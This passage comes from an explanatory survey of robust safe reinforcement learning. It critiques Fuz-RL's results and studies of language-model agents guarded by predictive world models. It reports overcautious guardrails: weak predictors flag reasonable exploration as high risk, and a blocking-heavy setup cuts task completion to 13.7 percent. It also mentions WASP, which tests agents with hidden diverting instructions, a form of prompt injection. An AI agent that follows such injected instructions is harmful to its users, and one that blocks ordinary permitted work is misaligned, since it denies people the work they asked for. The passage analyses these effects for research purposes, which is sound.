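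*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds robustness to three existing methods for learning under a safety limit. To estimate the value of the next state, the learner adds random noise of 10 or 15 different strengths to that state and estimates the value at each strength. It then combines the estimates with a Choquet integral, a kind of average in which a group of outcomes can have more weight than the sum of its members' weights. In theory, this can equal the lowest average over a set of possible weightings, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

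The implemented version seems less pessimistic than the theory. A neural network produces the weights, and Wan and colleagues describe passing them through a softmax, a function that makes them add up to 1, which reduces this type of Choquet integral to an ordinary weighted average. (An appendix mentions a different function, which wouldn't have this effect.) The network also learns its weights by matching the rewards and costs the agent received, so this step does not favour the worst case. The experiments therefore probably measure the effect of averaging over disturbances more than the effect of planning for the worst one.

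The main tests use a cart that balances a pole and a simulated drone. Each has to hold still in one task and follow a path in the other. Wan and colleagues varied the strength of each kind of disturbance. For the cart, the strongest push on the controls equalled the controller's own maximum force. The table shows results for one of the three base methods, which learns a penalty for harm like the multiplier λ, with and without the robust part. Each figure is an average over ten training runs with ten episodes each.

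| Task | Measure | Sensor noise | Push on the controls | Wrong mass, length or inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, hold still | Reward | 45 → 47 | 99 → 102 | 87 → 93 |
| | Violations | 40% → 34% | 27% → 24% | 27% → 22% |
| Cart, follow a path | Reward | 70 → 91 | 95 → 120 | 91 → 112 |
| | Violations | 35% → 38% | 18% → 18% | 21% → 22% |
| Drone, hold still | Reward | 164 → 161 | 58 → 67 | 142 → 156 |
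| | Violations | 13% → 7% | 52% → 43% | 28% → 13% |
| Drone, follow a path | Reward | 218 → 200 | 104 → 99 | 203 → 194 |
| | Violations | 48% → 28% | 81% → 64% | 58% → 38% |

The drone that follows a path shows the familiar trade-off. It earned 5 to 18 points less reward and broke the limit about 20 percentage points less often. The 18-point loss is large compared with the standard deviation of the results, which was 6 to 8 points, but the 5-point loss is small compared with a standard deviation of about 70. Across all three base methods, reward rose in 31 of 36 comparisons and fell in five, while violations fell in 29, rose in two and stayed the same in five.

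The choice of base method mattered at least as much as adding the robust part. Under sensor noise, another base method had a 4 percent violation rate and a reward of 151 on the same path, and adding the robust part raised its reward to 175 with no extra violations. An operator with a strict limit on violations would do better to switch to that method than to make the first one robust.

Each of these figures summarizes one kind of disturbance, so they don't give us either the best-estimate price or the worst case. Wan and colleagues compare their method with strict worst-case planning in one small problem, where a controller steers a moving object. The worst-case planner stayed inside less than a quarter of the permitted region. Their method earned 2.17 times as much reward, with a safety rate of 97 percent. But caution was bound to sacrifice a lot of reward in this test because, as in the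 exploding bandit, higher reward comes with more danger. Two of the four reward peaks lie just outside the safety limits.

Wan and colleagues also varied the number of noise strengths. With one strength, the agent often broke the limit, and with 25 it earned less reward. Values from 5 to 15 worked best. Because each added strength is larger than the last, the number of strengths acts much like a radius. Wan and colleagues found the best values by testing the agent in the disturbed world, as Ma and colleagues did for their radius.

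### Why robust training can raise ordinary scores

The best-estimate price can't be negative, because by definition no policy beats the best-estimate policy when the best estimate is right. If a robust agent scores higher than an ordinary one in an undisturbed world, then ordinary training hasn't found the best policy.

Robust training can help it get closer by acting as regularization, which means steering a learner away from solutions that fit accidents in its data. Suppose the delivery robot learns how fast to drive by trying every whole number of kilometres per hour a few times. The true score for speed v is

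10 − (v − 6)² / 4

so 6 km/h is best. The estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, so a speed may look best because it was lucky.

Now suppose that, in training, the robot's actual speed is equally likely to be the speed it chose, 1 km/h faster or 1 km/h slower. The robot then in effect judges each speed by the average estimated score for that speed and its two neighbours. This lowers every true score by a sixth of a point, so 6 km/h is still the best choice. But averaging three estimates cuts the standard deviation of the error from 2 points to about 1.2, so the robot is more likely to choose a speed near 6 km/h.

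The same training does harm if the best policy is close to a sharp drop in score. Suppose the score equals the speed up to 8 km/h and is zero above that because the wheels lose their grip. The average score for 8 km/h and its neighbours is (7 + 8 + 0)/3 = 5, while the average for 7 km/h and its neighbours is (6 + 7 + 8)/3 = 7. The robot therefore chooses 7 km/h. If its speed control is exact, it scores 7 when it could have scored 8. More data would not recover that point, because the loss comes from the disturbance and not from errors in the estimates.

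Robust training therefore can't raise the score in the unaltered world once ordinary training has found the best policy, and it tends to lower the score where that policy leaves no margin for error. Regularization, longer training or better base methods could each explain why the robust methods in *RobustRLlib* had their largest lead under the mildest changes. Separating these causes would require giving the robust and ordinary versions of a method the same amount of training and comparing them in the unaltered world.

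Methods that learn from old records gained less from robustness. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that the records may not cover the disturbances in the tests, and that the cautious updates these methods often use may limit the gains. Robust training may also have less overfitting to remove if ordinary methods of this kind are already cautious about actions missing from the records.

### Language-model agents with a predictive guardrail

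A language-model agent carries out tasks by using software or controlling a robot. Some of these agents have a predictive guardrail, in which a language model acts as the world model. Before each action, this model predicts the result and whether it would break a rule.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent has no predictor. In the second, it may consult one. In the third, a guardrail checks each action before it takes effect, blocks any it predicts to be too risky and prompts the agent for another. The table gives scores out of 100 for following the rules and for completing the task in digital office work. The same model served as both agent and predictor.

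| Model | Measure | No predictor | Optional advice | Required check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Safety | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| | Completion | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Safety | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| | Completion | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Safety | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| | Completion | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Safety | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |
| | Completion | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

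Required checks raised every model's safety score by 3 to 10 points, but three of the four models completed less of their work. Optional advice lowered the safety score of two models. The main results have no margins of error, but the study's three separate baselines for Qwen3.5-27B without a predictor range from 76.8 to 78.8, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

The results for simulated household tasks are more mixed. With required checks, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 20 to 33 percent for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell from 28 to 21 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash. It changed by less than two points for the other two models. Chance may play a larger part here, because GPT-5.6-Terra safely completed 22 percent of tasks with an optional predictor available and 27.5 percent without it, even though it never used the predictor on these tasks.

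The increase in computation is much clearer. Required checks used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) in the office tasks and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. The best-estimate price does not include this extra computation.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions against recorded tasks. Some predictors had high overall accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. High accuracy is easy to achieve when risks are rare. If 5 percent of actions are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95 percent of the time. Several predictors also found fewer of the risks when they had to look beyond the next action.

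Zhao and colleagues also replaced the explanations in the predictions for Qwen3.5-27B with irrelevant text, while the guardrail kept the original judgement of whether each action was risky. The safety score rose by 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. They take this as evidence that agents don't use the content of predictions faithfully. But the guardrail could still block the right actions, so the result suggests that blocking provided much of the safety, while the explanations helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task.

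Reversing the predictions entirely raised the safety score to 90.1, the highest in the experiment, and lowered completion to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score means little without the completion score.

### When a guardrail helps the agent finish

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a guardrail that also tells the agent how to change its plan. The agent, GPT-4o, operates a computer, and Qwen3-Max predicts the consequences of its actions. They used two sets of tests, OS-Harm and WASP.

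| | No guardrail | SafePred |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, tasks that kept to the rules | 87% | 99% |
| OS-Harm, tasks completed | 22% | 35% |
| WASP, tasks that kept to the rules | 54.8% | 97.6% |
| WASP, tasks completed | 63.1% | 97.6% |

By these figures, the agent completed more tasks with the guardrail than without it. One reason is that WASP tests the agent with hidden instructions meant to divert it from its task. An agent that follows them breaks the rules and may also fail to finish, so blocking them can improve both rule compliance and task completion. Some of the gain may also be ordinary help with the task, because the agent received advice from a second model and, without a guardrail, completed far fewer tasks than the agents in the other study.

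Delayed harm is the main argument for prediction, but the evidence on it is weaker than it looks. Chen, Liao and colleagues report that the guarded agent completed 35 percent of the 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks. That can't be right, since it would mean 15.4 tasks, and they give the same figure for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. They also report that the agent completed 42.9 percent of the other 56 tasks, or 24. If it completed 35 tasks in total, 11 were among the 44 with long-term risks, compared with 10 without a guardrail. The number of those 44 tasks in which the agent kept to the rules rose from 41 to 44.

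The share of OS-Harm tasks completed depended heavily on the quality of the predictor. It ranged from 19 to 38 percent across six predictors, compared with 22 percent without a guardrail. Chen, Liao and colleagues found that weaker models without special training often labelled reasonable exploration as high risk, which is a price of robustness caused by a poor world model. Extra training on the predictions of stronger models helped a small model only slightly. With every predictor except the best two, the agent kept to the rules in 92 to 94 percent of tasks, so the training gained at most about two tasks in 100. The training examples came from OS-Harm, so this gain may not carry over to new tasks.

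Even a good predictor raises false alarms. On recorded WASP tasks, SafePred wrongly labelled 4.5 percent of safe steps as unsafe. If these errors were independent, a task of 20 safe steps would have a 60 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The agent can often recover by proposing another action, but each new attempt takes more computation.

### From one predictor to a plausible set

None of these experiments tests a policy that has to be safe in every plausible world model. In the robot studies, researchers chose which parameters to vary and over what ranges, and they mostly reported averages. Nobody has shown that these ranges cover the conditions a robot meets outside the laboratory, so even the lowest score in these tests isn't a certified value. The possible consequences are even harder to list for an agent that uses the internet.

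The predictive guardrails check actions against a single world model. If that model fails to predict a danger, the guardrail lets the action through. In this respect they resemble planning with the best estimate more than the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, in which any sufficiently probable model can block an action.

A designer could move towards a plausible set of world models by using several predictors and blocking an action if any of them flags it as unsafe. If five predictors each raised false alarms independently on 4.5 percent of safe steps, the guardrail would block about 21 percent of safe steps. It would block at least as many safe steps as the predictor with the most false alarms would block alone, so adding a weak model that flags exploration as dangerous could leave the agent almost unable to act. If the predictors were trained on similar data, their false alarms would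 overlap more and the guardrail would block fewer safe steps, but they would also be more likely to miss the same dangers.
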